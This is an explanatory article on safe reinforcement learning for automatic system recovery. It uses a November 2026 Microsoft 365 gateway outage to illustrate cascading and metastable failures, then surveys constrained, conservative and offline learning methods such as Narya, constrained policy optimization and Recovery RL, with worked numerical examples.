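# Safe reinforcement learning for automatic system recovery: keeping learned repairs from spreading failures

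## How an automatic repair can make a failure worse

Automatic system recovery means letting software, rather than an engineer, repair a running system when part of it fails. The system may be a cloud service, a power grid or other infrastructure that people constantly depend on. Most repairs are simple, such as restarting a server, moving traffic elsewhere, undoing a recent change, or rejecting some requests so that the rest get through (load shedding). A recovery policy is the rule that chooses a repair based on the measurements the failing system still provides. Engineers have usually written these rules by hand, but a policy can also be trained with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by acting and receiving a score for the results. Safe reinforcement learning covers methods meant to keep both the training and the trained policy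 from doing unacceptable harm.

An automatic repair can spread the failure it is meant to fix. Every repair changes the system, and a change that helps with one fault mode (a distinct way in which a system can go wrong, such as a full disk or a broken network link) can make another worse. The danger is greatest with a new fault mode that appears in neither the policy's training data nor its designers' models. In November 2026, a very large cloud service failed in this way while ordinary automation was handling repairs.

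### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026

Exchange Online, the email service inside Microsoft 365, went down worldwide at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and stayed down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Some British health services cancelled operations, and some staff went back to paper records. Jason Henderson, the Microsoft president in charge of the engineering group involved, told his staff that the outage had hit customers harder than any earlier Exchange Online incident, according to Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026).

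The servers that failed were network gateways, which receive connections to email and other services. Microsoft (2026), in its post-incident report of 20 November, traced the outage to a latent Windows defect that was introduced by a software change enabled in July and affected the particular configuration these gateways used. Under certain loads, processes inside a gateway server competed for the same lock, which lets only one process at a time use a shared resource. Requests piled up behind the lock until the server ran out of processor time and memory and stopped responding. The change had been running worldwide for more than three months without visible trouble. The Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explained, in a post quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), that the company's load tests had missed the defect because they relied on weaker hardware with fewer processor cores,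 where processes compete less for the lock.

Three ordinary conditions then coincided. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused timeouts in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service. Software responded with a failover, an automatic switch to a standby route, and the standby was a gateway that Exchange Online also used. This sequence comes from the final report, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Meanwhile, nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service, which Microsoft attributed to an unrelated issue the day before in its preliminary account and to planned maintenance in its final one. The North American daytime peak came last. Microsoft judged that the three conditions together were within the normal operating range and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

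When the first servers locked up, traffic management software sent their users to healthy ones. Lamanna's post, which Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes at length, describes such rerouting as frequent and as "normally what makes the service resilient". This time the extra traffic made the healthy servers more likely to hit the same defect. The failure spread through the fleet in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. (Lamanna gave this figure for the gateway servers generally; the final report gives it for North America, according to IBTimes UK and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).) Once North American capacity was exhausted, the software moved traffic to other regions, and the failure spread there too. Partitions between groups of servers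 should have stopped the spread, but a separate fault had disabled them.

The two automatic repairs in this outage, the Teams failover and the redirection of users, were both the right response to the faults their designers had in mind. Nobody has reported that a learned policy took part, and Microsoft said the outage had nothing to do with AI agents or a cyberattack. The case is still relevant to learned policies because any recovery policy that can redirect traffic carries the same risk, whether an engineer wrote it or training produced it.

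### How a cascade works

A cascading failure spreads because each failed part adds load or errors to the parts still working. The following toy example uses invented numbers, except for the 14%, which is based on the real case.

A hundred identical servers share 80 units of load, and each can carry at most one unit. With all of them running, each works at 80% of its limit. Take 14 out for maintenance and the remaining 86 run at 93%, which is tight but harmless. Take out seven more and 79 servers face 80 units, or 101% each. If an overloaded server fails outright instead of merely slowing down, the rest follow:

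| Servers in service | Load on each |
|---|---|
| 100 | 80% |
| 86 | 93% |
| 79 | 101% |
| 60 | 133% |
| 20 | 400% |

The collapse also speeds up, leaving operators much less time to respond by the middle than they had at the beginning. Losing one server out of a hundred adds less than one percentage point to the load on each of the others, but losing one when only forty are left adds about five.

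A hidden defect can be treated in this example as a limit that is lower than anyone believes. Suppose every server locks up at 95%. Maintenance alone is safe because it raises the load only to 93%, and two extra units of traffic alone are safe because 82 units on 100 servers is a load of 82%. Together they put 82 units on 86 servers, which is 95.3%, and the cascade starts. An operator who sees 95% on the dashboard and believes the limit is 100% has no reason to act. The gateways failed in roughly this way, when a drop in capacity and a shift of traffic, each harmless by itself, together crossed a threshold that nobody knew about.

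Redirection lets the first failure reach the last server, so one protection is to forbid it between certain groups of servers. If the hundred servers are divided into ten sealed groups of ten, each with eight units of load, a group that loses three servers has seven machines for eight units and will probably collapse. Its customers, a tenth of the total, lose service, but the rest are unaffected. Engineers call the share of a system that a fault or an action can affect its blast radius, and they call the barriers between groups bulkheads. Free redirection would usually have kept that tenth online, but with a small chance of everyone losing service. Which is better depends on how often such a total failure would happen, and few operators can know that in advance. Since the outage, Microsoft has leaned towards bulkheads. It plans smaller failure zones, partitioned gateway capacity and a different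 failover for Teams, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). Amanda Silver, the vice president who set out its programme of repairs, added load shedding and the partitioning of traffic by geography.

### When a failure outlasts its cause

So far the load has stayed at 80 units, but in practice it rises during a failure because programs that receive no answer resend their requests. These retries help with small failures, and some services depend on them. During the November outage, Exchange Online extended the period for which it keeps retrying undelivered mail from 24 to 48 hours, El Cronista reported, and Microsoft found no business messages permanently lost. But when a service is already overloaded, retries add to its load.

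Retries can even keep a failure going after its original cause is gone. Suppose the hundred servers from the earlier example are all healthy with 80 units of load, and each client tries a request up to three times. If a network fault makes every request fail for one minute, the clients retry and the load rises to 240 units. When the network recovers, the servers are still healthy and the number of customers has not changed, but 240 units are arriving at servers that can handle 100. Assume that each request now waits so long that its client gives up before the answer arrives. The servers' work is then wasted, every request counts as a failure, and every client retries, which keeps the load at 240. The same servers with the same customers can therefore stay indefinitely either at 80 units with everything working or at 240 units with nothing working.

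Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. A metastable failure has a trigger that pushes the system into the bad condition and a sustaining loop that keeps it there after the trigger has gone. In the example, the trigger is the network fault and the loop is the retrying. They argued that the loop should be called the root cause because many different triggers can start it, although investigators tend to blame the trigger. They also noted that operators commonly run their systems in a "vulnerable state", where everything works but a large enough trigger would cause a metastable failure. Avoiding this state is expensive. The toy system would be immune only at 33 units of load or fewer, since three times 33 still fits on a hundred servers, and few companies would pay for servers that are two-thirds idle.

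*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 such failures at 11 organisations, found in public incident reports. It classifies at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade as metastable. Retries were the most common sustaining loop, present in more than half of the cases. These figures suggest that the pattern is not just a rare oddity, but they cannot give a rate for all outages because companies choose which incidents to write up and how fully.

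Ending a metastable failure takes a different kind of repair from preventing one. In the example, restarting servers does not help, and it removes capacity while they restart. The repair has to break the loop, either by telling clients to stop retrying or by admitting only 33 of the 80 units until answers begin to arrive on time, then gradually letting the others back in. The second option deliberately turns away nearly 60% of customers, so a policy that had learned to value every served request might well have learned to avoid it.

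The second half of the Microsoft outage looks much like this. Engineers restarted many servers, tried to bypass suspect components and changed some of the machines, but none of it had worked by 22:00 UTC on the first day, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, reproduced in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. Over the next few hours they shifted traffic and returned servers to service, which brought a limited recovery, but those servers soon locked up again as traffic reached them. The backlog of waiting requests could overwhelm a returning machine immediately, according to Mint (2026), which drew on Lamanna's account. Exchange Online did not recover even after Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint had moved off the gateway and the American peak had passed. This fits a sustaining loop, though imperfectly, because the July defect was still in place until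 engineers reversed it, and a textbook metastable failure does not need an ongoing defect to sustain it. Stability returned only after they had both undone the July change and disabled some of the automatic redirection.

### One recovery decision in the terms of reinforcement learning

Suppose a recovery policy had been controlling the gateway at 16:30 UTC on 12 November, ten minutes into the main failure. Reinforcement learning has a few terms for describing the policy's situation.

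The state is everything about the system that affects what happens next, such as which servers have locked up, how many requests are waiting, which version of the code each machine runs, and how much room other regions have. The policy receives only an observation, a partial reading of that state from error rates, processor figures and health checks. It then picks an action from a fixed list, such as restarting five servers, redirecting their users, shedding a tenth of the load, rolling back the latest change, waiting, or calling an engineer. A minute later it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A natural choice is the negative of the number of failed requests in that minute. By then the state has changed, partly because of the action, and the policy chooses again. Such a chain of choices is called a Markov decision process, or a partially observable Markov decision process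 when the policy cannot observe the whole state.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first minute, r₁ for the second and so on, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. The choice of γ matters in recovery because it determines how much a later failure counts against a repair that helps now. Suppose shedding load loses 10 units of reward at once and nothing afterward, while redirecting traffic loses nothing at first but later causes a collapse that loses 50. With γ at 0.9 per minute and the collapse ten minutes away, the future loss counts as about 17, so shedding load is the better choice. If the collapse is twenty minutes away, the same loss counts as only about 6, so a policy that correctly maximizes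 the designer's discounted reward will redirect traffic and cause the collapse.

The real delay was far longer, with the Teams failover coming about 15 hours before the main outage. Even with a high γ of 0.99 per minute, discounting over 15 hours shrinks a loss to about one ten-thousandth of its size. Raising γ further only partly helps, because the learner must still work out which of the many events in those 15 hours contributed to the outage, a problem called credit assignment. The failover presumably relieved the timeouts that had triggered it, so it would look like a success in a training log.

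A policy that always takes the action it currently rates highest never finds out whether another would have been better, so a learner also has to explore, which means trying actions whose effects it cannot yet predict. A bad guess only wastes time in a video game, but on a live email gateway it harms the hospitals and courts that rely on the service. If the guess is bad enough, there may be no quick way to restore the earlier state and try again.

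### Why learning is attractive here, and why it is dangerous

Recovery has much of what reinforcement learning needs. The same choices recur, and routine failures in a large fleet constantly supply examples. The choices also form sequences whose effects arrive late, which reinforcement learning is designed to handle. When Microsoft restored its gateways, each server had to be taken out of service, restarted, fixed, restarted again and returned to the pool, El Cronista reported. Engineers did this in groups that sometimes exceeded half of a region, according to Mint. The size of the group matters. In the toy example, ten repaired servers returned alone to 80 units of waiting load would each face eight times their limit and fail within moments, whereas eighty returned together would just cope. Decisions about how many machines to hold back, how much load to admit and when to admit it affect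 one another, and a hand-written rule may handle them badly.

The other attraction of automatic repair is speed. The cascade took under two hours. Microsoft's engineers needed until 19:20 UTC, three hours after the first alert, to establish that the surviving servers were overloaded because other servers were missing, not because traffic had increased. They took about five more hours to identify the competing processes behind the stalls. According to Reuters, Silver described a "fog of war" in which responders sent more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats while their diagnostic data was spread across separate tracking systems. Microsoft now wants to resolve such incidents worldwide within an hour. Its plans include AI agents, but only to help engineers read system health data faster, which is a smaller step than letting the agents choose repairs.

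That three-hour confusion also shows how the danger begins, because a surge of traffic and a loss of servers can both produce high load on every machine that still responds, yet they call for different repairs. Spreading users across more regions is sensible in a surge if the other regions have room. If load is triggering a defect, spreading users carries the failure into those regions. A policy whose observations don't distinguish the two cases must choose the same action for both, and it will tend to choose the one that suited the more common case in its training data.

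The more common case will usually be the harmless one. According to Silver's memo, Lamanna told an internal review that the affected component had gone through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". A learner trained on those failures would be very confident that the usual repair works. More data of that kind would have made it more confident, but with no better grounds on 12 November. *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026), a survey of patterns in published incident reports, describes the human side of the same problem. Repairs to live systems are risky partly because they are uncommon, so the tools are less mature and people are less practised, and an organisation that often has to make one kind of repair has good reason to automate it. If so, the incidents left for people are disproportionately strange ones, and a policy trained on routine incidents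 has little to offer there. Keeping people in charge does not remove the hazard either. Hochstein has long suspected that a manual step taken to fix a minor incident often contributes to major ones.

A repair can also make a failure worse by shifting load onto other servers. In the toy example, restarting seven servers out of a hundred briefly raises the load on the others from 80% to 86% of capacity, which causes no noticeable problem. With 14 servers already in maintenance, restarting the same seven raises it to 101%. A record of a thousand successful restarts provides very little evidence that this one is safe unless it includes the conditions of each restart and some of them took place with as little spare capacity. A designer also has to judge restarts together, because seven copies of a policy, each restarting one slow server for good local reasons, can jointly cause an overload that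 no single restart would.

### Five ways to limit the risk

Researchers and engineers have responded to these difficulties in five broad ways. Some would let a policy learn on the live system, with a set limit on the harm it may cause while learning. Others would train it only on records of past incidents, so that no customer is harmed by an experiment. A third group expects any learned policy to make mistakes and would place a guard between the policy and the system, a separate component that can block, replace or undo the policy's actions. A fourth would broaden the training, using simulators and deliberately caused faults to show the policy many more kinds of failure than have occurred in the past. The most cautious group would use learned policies only for familiar faults and leave unfamiliar ones to simple automation and to people.

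Engineers can combine several of these approaches, and the disagreements are mostly about facts. People disagree about how often serious faults are new and whether a policy can recognise a new one. They also disagree about whether there is always a safe alternative when a person or another system blocks the policy's action, since waiting, restarting and redirecting each failed at least once in November. Another open question is how much testing can reveal about faults nobody anticipated.

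## The case for learning on the live system within limits

The effects of a repair on a large running system are very hard to predict. For example, whether software can move a customer's work off a failing machine depends on the network, the size of the job, the condition of the hardware and what the customer is doing, and engineers cannot measure all of these. Supporters of live learning conclude that the way to find out is to try different repairs on real machines and count the results. Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*, called such exploration "indispensable".

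Written rules also become outdated. Levy and colleagues, most of whom worked on Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, described how restarting a machine at the first warning works well while most failures come from temporary hardware trouble, but is no longer the best repair once permanent faults become more common. Similarly, low processor speed can be a good sign of a coming failure until an update starts lowering the speed on purpose to save energy, after which the old rule takes healthy machines out of service. A team that always applies the same repair may notice neither change, because it never sees what another repair would have achieved. Its records don't show this either, which makes learning harder for methods that use only records, such as conservative Q-learning.

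The usual alternative, in which developers adjust the rules themselves, also involves experimenting. Levy and colleagues noted that developers tend to change a rule after a customer complains, without testing whether the change helps overall, and then change it back when another customer complains. A controlled trial would at least measure the change's overall effect.

### Narya, a learner inside Azure

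Narya, a system built by Levy and colleagues, began running in Azure in June 2019. Azure rents out virtual machines, software computers that share a physical host, and Narya is designed to act before a host fails. It predicts failures with 51 hand-written rules and a trained model that looks seven days ahead. About 79% of the hosts it flagged had the suspected fault, and it caught about half of the failures it was meant to catch. Because about one flagged host in five was a false alarm, doing nothing had to be one of Narya's options.

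| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | The host carries on, which gives a baseline for comparison |
| Avoid | Azure prefers other hosts for new virtual machines |
| Block | The host receives no new virtual machines, by default for seven days |
| Live migration | Running virtual machines move to other hosts with very little disruption |
| Service healing | Azure disconnects the virtual machines and moves them to healthy hosts, which interrupts them |
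| Soft reboot | The host's operating system reloads while its virtual machines pause briefly |
| Investigate | Azure shuts the host down and sends it for diagnosis |

Narya picks from a short list of action sequences that engineers have defined, such as blocking a host, migrating what it can and then sending the host for diagnosis. The choices are limited because a bad sequence could hurt many customers.

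Narya has two ways of choosing a repair. The simpler is an A/B test, in which Narya assigns flagged hosts at random to different repairs, counts the interruptions that follow, and adopts the best repair once the difference is statistically significant. Each host keeps the same repair throughout an experiment, because otherwise a faulty disk that failed under one repair would distort the results for the next.

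The second way is a multi-armed bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that treats each decision as separate and shifts towards the better action as results come in. Narya uses a version called Thompson sampling. For each action it draws a plausible interruption rate at random,

θ ~ Gamma(1 + interruptions so far, 1 + hosts treated so far),

and takes the action with the lowest draw. Suppose one repair has led to 4 interruptions on 10 hosts and another to 2 on 10. The second looks better, though luck could explain the gap, and the formula selects it about 77% of the time. With 40 and 20 interruptions on 100 hosts each, it selects the second more than 99% of the time. Narya also gives older results less weight, until after about three months they hardly count, so that the choice can follow a changing system. The interruptions include any on the hosts that received the migrated machines.

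Narya limits this exploration in several ways. Engineers prohibit some actions for some kinds of failure. Each action has a minimum and a maximum probability. The maximum limits how strongly the bandit reacts to a few bad results, and the minimum, usually 5% or 10%, ensures that it keeps testing every permitted action. If the bandit has too little data, Narya falls back on the A/B probabilities. Narya also caps how many hosts in a cluster one rule can block at once, and it can limit the rate of repairs, which Levy and colleagues justified partly by the risk of cascading failures. In their simulations of one disk fault, the bandit without these limits settled on a single action in 27% of runs, and in about a fifth of those it settled on the worst one.

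Levy and colleagues reported, after Narya had run in production for 15 months, that it had cut virtual-machine interruptions by 26% compared with the previous fixed strategy. Always choosing the best of the tested actions would have cut them by 35%. Both figures are estimates for March 2020 and cover only the hardware-related failures that Narya handled. The team compared each tested action with the old one and projected the difference onto the whole fleet. The monthly estimate ranged from about 20% to 40%, except in July, when it jumped because a firmware fix caused one rule to flag many healthy hosts. The team adjusted the July figure because it made the old strategy look worse than it would have been, as engineers would probably have corrected the rule.

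The individual experiments may be better evidence for live learning than the average. Soft reboots had done well in a few offline tests, so the team had Narya try them on 51 hosts with disk-controller errors. None succeeded, because the hosts failed checks that must pass before a soft reboot can start. In another experiment, on storage timeouts, doing nothing looked slightly better until late March 2020, when blocking and migrating became consistently better. The team never established what had changed, but the bandit adapted, whereas a fixed rule would have been wrong either before the change or after it.

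It is much less clear how far this carries over to a large outage. Each of Narya's experiments acts on one host, and its statistics assume that hosts do not affect one another, but in a cascade they do. If a repair pushes load from one group of servers onto the comparison group, the comparison group does worse and the repair looks better than it is. Narya also waits 10 to 30 days to see the effect of a repair, and the typical A/B test needed about a month to reach a conclusion, while the gateway failure of November 2026 spread in under two hours. That failure came from a software defect, and Narya left out failures caused by software.

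Live trials also depend on failures recurring. *BanditRepair* (2016), an earlier proposal to explore repairs for software bugs while a program runs, explicitly relies on the fact that "the same failure happens again and again". A new fault mode has not yet recurred, and if it takes down a region, nobody will want more such outages in order to gather data.

Microsoft has extended the approach in Narya's successor, Azure Failure Prediction & Detection, which became operational in 2024. It adds contextual bandits, which also use information about the particular host when choosing an action. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, claim that it reduced reboots by a further 36% or more. That figure comes from Microsoft's own product blog, and the system still deals mainly with hardware such as solid-state drives, along with selected software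 faults. Other work on Azure-style hosts takes different approaches. *Deoxys* (2024) uses causal inference to choose repairs for unhealthy hosts, which belongs with the case for learning from past incidents. *Orchestrating Cross-Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* describes PANACEA, which runs on millions of hosts and combines signals from hosts, virtual machines and applications to find partial failures that ordinary monitoring misses. Its designers promise "safe mitigation", which need not involve learning.

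### A budget for bad repairs

A bandit is a poor fit for choices that depend on one another, such as how many repaired gateways to hold back and when to let traffic return. For those, researchers usually add a cost to the Markov decision process. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The policy π still earns rewards, but each step now also has a cost c, for example 1 for a repair that makes matters worse and 0 otherwise. The learner must solve

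maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected return, d is the budget, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost, discounted in the same way as reward:

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

If each run of the process is one incident and discounting is slight, a budget of 0.10 allows about ten bad repairs per hundred incidents.

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a price. It subtracts from the return any spending above the budget, multiplied by a number λ (lambda) called the multiplier:

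L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The learner then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Improve the policy as though each reward r were r − λc.
3. Raise the multiplier if the measured cost was over budget, or lower it if the cost was under.

The third step uses the formula λ_new = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size. With a multiplier of 2, a step size of 0.5, a measured cost of 0.14 and a budget of 0.10, the new multiplier is

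2 + 0.5 × (0.14 − 0.10) = 2.02.

Before the update, the policy would accept one more bad repair for any gain of more than 2 units of reward. Now the gain must exceed 2.02, which is a very small correction for a policy that is 40% over budget. If the cost stayed at 0.14, the policy would remain over budget for the fifty updates needed to bring the multiplier to 3.

As Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the method can be expected to produce an acceptable policy only at the end of training. This is its main weakness on a live system, where customers bear the consequences of every policy along the way. They tested the method on simulated robots that were rewarded for running in a circle and penalized for leaving a safe zone. A four-legged robot stayed roughly within its penalty limit until about the 350th round of training. It then learned to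 run, and its penalties jumped faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit, but it could also greatly reduce their reward.

A fixed penalty worked no better. With a penalty of 1, the four-legged robot behaved very unsafely, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. An operator who sets the penalty for a failed repair by judgement could easily miss such a narrow range.

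### Keeping each update within the budget

Achiam and colleagues' method, constrained policy optimization, is designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. It collects data with the current policy and uses them to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the greatest expected gain in reward among those predicted to stay within budget. If errors have taken the policy over budget and no small change would bring it back, the next update reduces cost without regard to reward.

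The estimates are good only near the current policy, so the method limits the size of each step. The limit, δ (delta), applies to the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how differently they choose. Achiam and colleagues proved that the cost after an update can exceed the budget by at most

√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε (epsilon) is the largest difference that the new policy's choice of action makes to expected future cost in any state. This is a real guarantee, but often a loose one. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. Even if no state's ε were above 0.001, the excess could reach 1.4, which is fourteen times a budget of 0.10.

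The method did far better in experiments than the bound guarantees. The cost matched the limit almost exactly in the simplest environments and approximately in the harder ones. Some of the remaining error came from approximations in the practical version, and Achiam and colleagues offset most of it by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a later variant that improves the reward and then uses a projection to restore the constraint, so every update has a permissible solution. This variant performed as well as earlier methods or better.

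An operator relying on any of this must make two assumptions. The first is that the initial policy is already within budget; otherwise, the early updates go toward bringing it there. The second, more serious assumption is that the operator can collect the many runs of the current policy, on the system as it now is, that the estimates need. Designers can let a simulated robot leave the safe zone thousands of times while they collect those runs, but an operator can't allow that in a cloud region.

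### Handing control to a backup policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) divides control between two policies. A task policy optimizes reward without regard to safety, and a second policy takes over when danger is near and steers back towards safer conditions. The paper calls the second one the recovery policy, but it is a backup for the learner, whatever the learner's task.

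The switch depends on a learned estimate of risk, Q_risk(s, a), which is the discounted probability that taking action a in state s will lead to a violation. The learner trains it with the rule

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if the state is already a violation and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a chosen threshold, the backup policy acts instead. In a cloud service, the task policy might propose redirecting all of a failing region's users. With an estimated risk of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.1, the backup would intervene, perhaps by shedding load.

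Discounting can hide a late collapse from the risk estimate, just as it hid one from the reward. With γ_risk at 0.9 per minute, a collapse certain to follow in ten minutes has an estimated risk of about 0.35, and one certain to follow in twenty minutes has an estimated risk of about 0.12. A threshold of 0.15 would stop only the first. Setting γ_risk to 1 makes the estimate a plain probability of violation, but credit assignment remains difficult.

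Thananjeyan and colleagues measured successes per violation during training. Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and about 3 times higher on a surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles. The robot result comes from three runs of each method. The researchers left formal guarantees to future work.

Two of their findings matter more for live repair than the headline ratios. First, the method did much worse without advance training on recorded violations, which the researchers had produced by deliberately steering simulated agents into walls and blocks. Switching off live updates to the risk estimate and the backup policy did much less harm. Most of the method's safety therefore seems to have come from the recorded violations, which a power grid operator cannot produce by causing blackouts. Second, in most tasks the backup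 policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the method had detected the danger but the backup could not get out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging because the same alarm could summon a person, although during a fast cascade a person may not have a good action left either.

A shield, which is a guard derived from a formal model, also replaces dangerous actions, but its designers must know much more about the system beforehand. Recovery RL works without that extra knowledge but doesn't provide a shield's proof of safety.

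### Staying close to current practice

Conservative exploration sets a different limit. It compares the learner with a baseline, usually the procedure that operators already use, and demands that the learner's cumulative reward never fall far behind. If r_t is the learner's reward on incident t and b_t is what the baseline would have earned, then at every point T

r₁ + … + r_T ≥ (1 − α)(b₁ + … + b_T),

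where α is the shortfall the operator will tolerate.

Suppose the existing procedure repairs 90% of incidents, each successful repair earns 1 unit of reward, and α is 5%. The learner starts by copying the procedure, which builds up a small reserve. It may try an unproven repair only if the inequality would still hold even if that repair earned nothing. After 19 incidents, its expected reward is 17.1 units. The requirement after 20 is 0.95 × 18, which is also 17.1, so it can try one unproven repair. It can try about one in every twenty incidents, and more if the experiments turn out well.

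This promise is easy for an operator to understand, and it holds both during and after training. But it depends on knowing the worst possible result of an experiment. The calculation assumed that a failed repair loses one incident's worth of reward. If a failed repair could instead bring down a region and lose a thousand units, the learner would have to accumulate reward over roughly 22,000 incidents before it could risk a single trial. Narya's limits, by contrast, include a minimum amount of exploration and don't promise a total result close to the old strategy's.

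### When one bad repair is a regional outage

How well a budget limits harm depends on how its cost is defined. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose a 0/1 cost because it is easier to specify than a graded one, which was reasonable for robots that must not hit a wall. In recovery, a failed restart and a regional outage count the same under a budget of 10 bad repairs per 1,000. The following invented figures compare three policies over 1,000 repairs each.

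| Policy | Bad repairs | Average interruptions per repair | Average in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten failed restarts, each interrupting 20 virtual machines | 10 | 0.2 | 20 |
| B: nine such restarts, and one outage interrupting 20,000 | 10 | 20.2 | 2,018 |
| C: every repair works, after briefly interrupting 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Policies A and B both meet the budget exactly. A learner could improve its score by replacing two failed restarts with one regional outage.

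An obvious fix is to base the cost on the harm done, measured by the number of virtual machines interrupted. This separates B from A, and the CMDP needs no other change because its costs can be any numbers. However, the average costs of B and C are still almost equal, although few operators would be indifferent between them.

Tail-risk measures deal with this by looking only at the worst outcomes. The best known is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost in the worst share of cases, shown for the worst 1% in the last column. A learner can estimate it from samples with the formula

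CVaR_β = the smallest value, over all u, of u + E[max(Z − u, 0)] / (1 − β),

where Z is the cost of a repair and β is 0.99 for the worst 1%. For policy B the best u is 20. The average excess over 20 is 19.98, and dividing by 0.01 and adding 20 gives 2,018. Requiring this number to stay under a limit rules out B and allows C. The Lagrangian method can handle such limits too. Achiam and colleagues cite a 2015 method by Chow, Ghavamzadeh and others that trades return against tail risk and learns the price of the risk as it trains.

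Neither reply helps the learner detect the risk of an outage that has not yet happened. Suppose policy B causes its outage once in 100,000 repairs. A sample of 1,000 repairs has about a 1% chance of including one, and in the other 99% of samples B looks much like A on every measure in the table. To have a 95% chance of seeing one such outage, the learner needs about 300,000 repairs. Narya's repair engine handled hundreds to thousands of requests a day, so at 1,000 a day this would take about 300 days, and the learner would discover the risk only by causing a regional outage. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), which belongs with the case for training on more faults, notes that the problem is circular, because a learner needs many examples of unsafe behaviour to become safe, and every example it produces is a failure to be safe.

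### Which guarantees survive a new fault

A new fault mode can change the system's dynamics, meaning the probability that each action leads to each next state. The July 2026 software change did this to Microsoft's gateways, so even a risk estimate that had been accurate for years could still have rated redirection as safe afterward.

The Lagrangian method loses its guarantee in that situation but can still partly correct itself. If the new fault raised the measured cost from 0.10 to 1.00, the multiplier in the earlier example would rise by 0.45 per update instead of 0.02. However, each update needs a batch of incidents, and one large outage counts as only one. The bound for constrained policy optimization compares two policies on the same system, so it does not cover a system that changes between them. Thananjeyan and colleagues observed that Recovery RL has theoretical properties similar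 to those of earlier methods with proofs if the designer knows the system's dynamics. After a new fault, the designer no longer knows them.

The guarantee of conservative exploration still holds, but it offers little protection within a single outage. After 10,000 routine incidents at the baseline success rate of 90%, the learner in the earlier example has enough margin to fail 526 times in a row and still meet the guarantee. All of those failures could fall within one outage that the old procedure would have handled well. An operator can avoid this by also limiting how far the learner may fall below the baseline within each incident, but the learner would then improve much more slowly.

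Narya's simplest limits are the most reliable. A cap on how many hosts the software may block at one time does not depend on any prediction, so it still applies when every prediction is wrong. But it limits only the number of actions, and the harm from each can vary. It contains the damage only if one host's failure cannot spread to the rest, and in November the partitions that should have prevented this were already no longer working.

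## The case for learning only from past incidents

A cap or a budget limits the harm that trial repairs can do, but software still tries repairs of uncertain effect on machines that customers are using. Some researchers oppose this because an untested repair may itself cause an outage. They think a recovery policy should stay close to what operators have already done and learn only from records of past incidents, without acting on the system during training. Training this way is called offline reinforcement learning.

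There is good evidence that repairs can be dangerous. Li, Cai and Lou (2026), in *Pilot Execution*, studied 75 serious production failures in eight widely used systems where the recovery itself went wrong. Automatic recovery accounted for 61% of them and manual recovery for the rest. In one case, a server running the database HBase crashed while reading a corrupted log file. HBase moved its work to other servers, which then read the same file and crashed too. Li and colleagues found their cases by searching issue trackers for words such as "failover" and "retry", so the study doesn't show how often recovery fails. They also objected to small live trials, because machines differ in hardware and workload. A repair that works on one machine may fail on another, and the trial can itself start a cascade.

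### Improving a written rule from its own records

The idea of training a recovery policy goes back at least to Zhu and Yuan's *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Automatic Error Recovery* (2007). In *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies*, Shani and Meek argued for doing so without any exploration. Large data centres already repair machines with hand-written rules and log the results. A typical rule tries a quick repair a few times before moving to a stronger one. Restarting a service takes about 5 seconds, rebooting the machine 10 minutes, and reinstalling its software 2 hours, while a technician may take two weeks. Each log entry lists the first error message, the repairs that followed, and the messages after each repair until the machine was healthy.

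Shani and Meek compared two ways of using such a log. The simpler one looks up every past session that began with the same history h of messages and repairs, and averages what happened after each possible next repair a:

Q(h, a) = average remaining cost of the logged sessions in which a followed h.

The policy then picks the repair with the lowest average. The other way uses the log to estimate a model of the hidden faults, including how often each repair fixes each fault and which messages each fault produces. A planning algorithm then computes a policy for that model.

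They tested both on simulated machines. The table gives the average cost of a repair session in the smallest and largest cases.

| Policy | 2 fault types | 8 fault types |
|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation rule | 21.6 | 28,978 |
| Averages over full histories | 17.3 | 54,585 |
| Model learned from the log | 17.3 | 18,303 |
| Model given the true faults during training | 17.3 | 15,693 |
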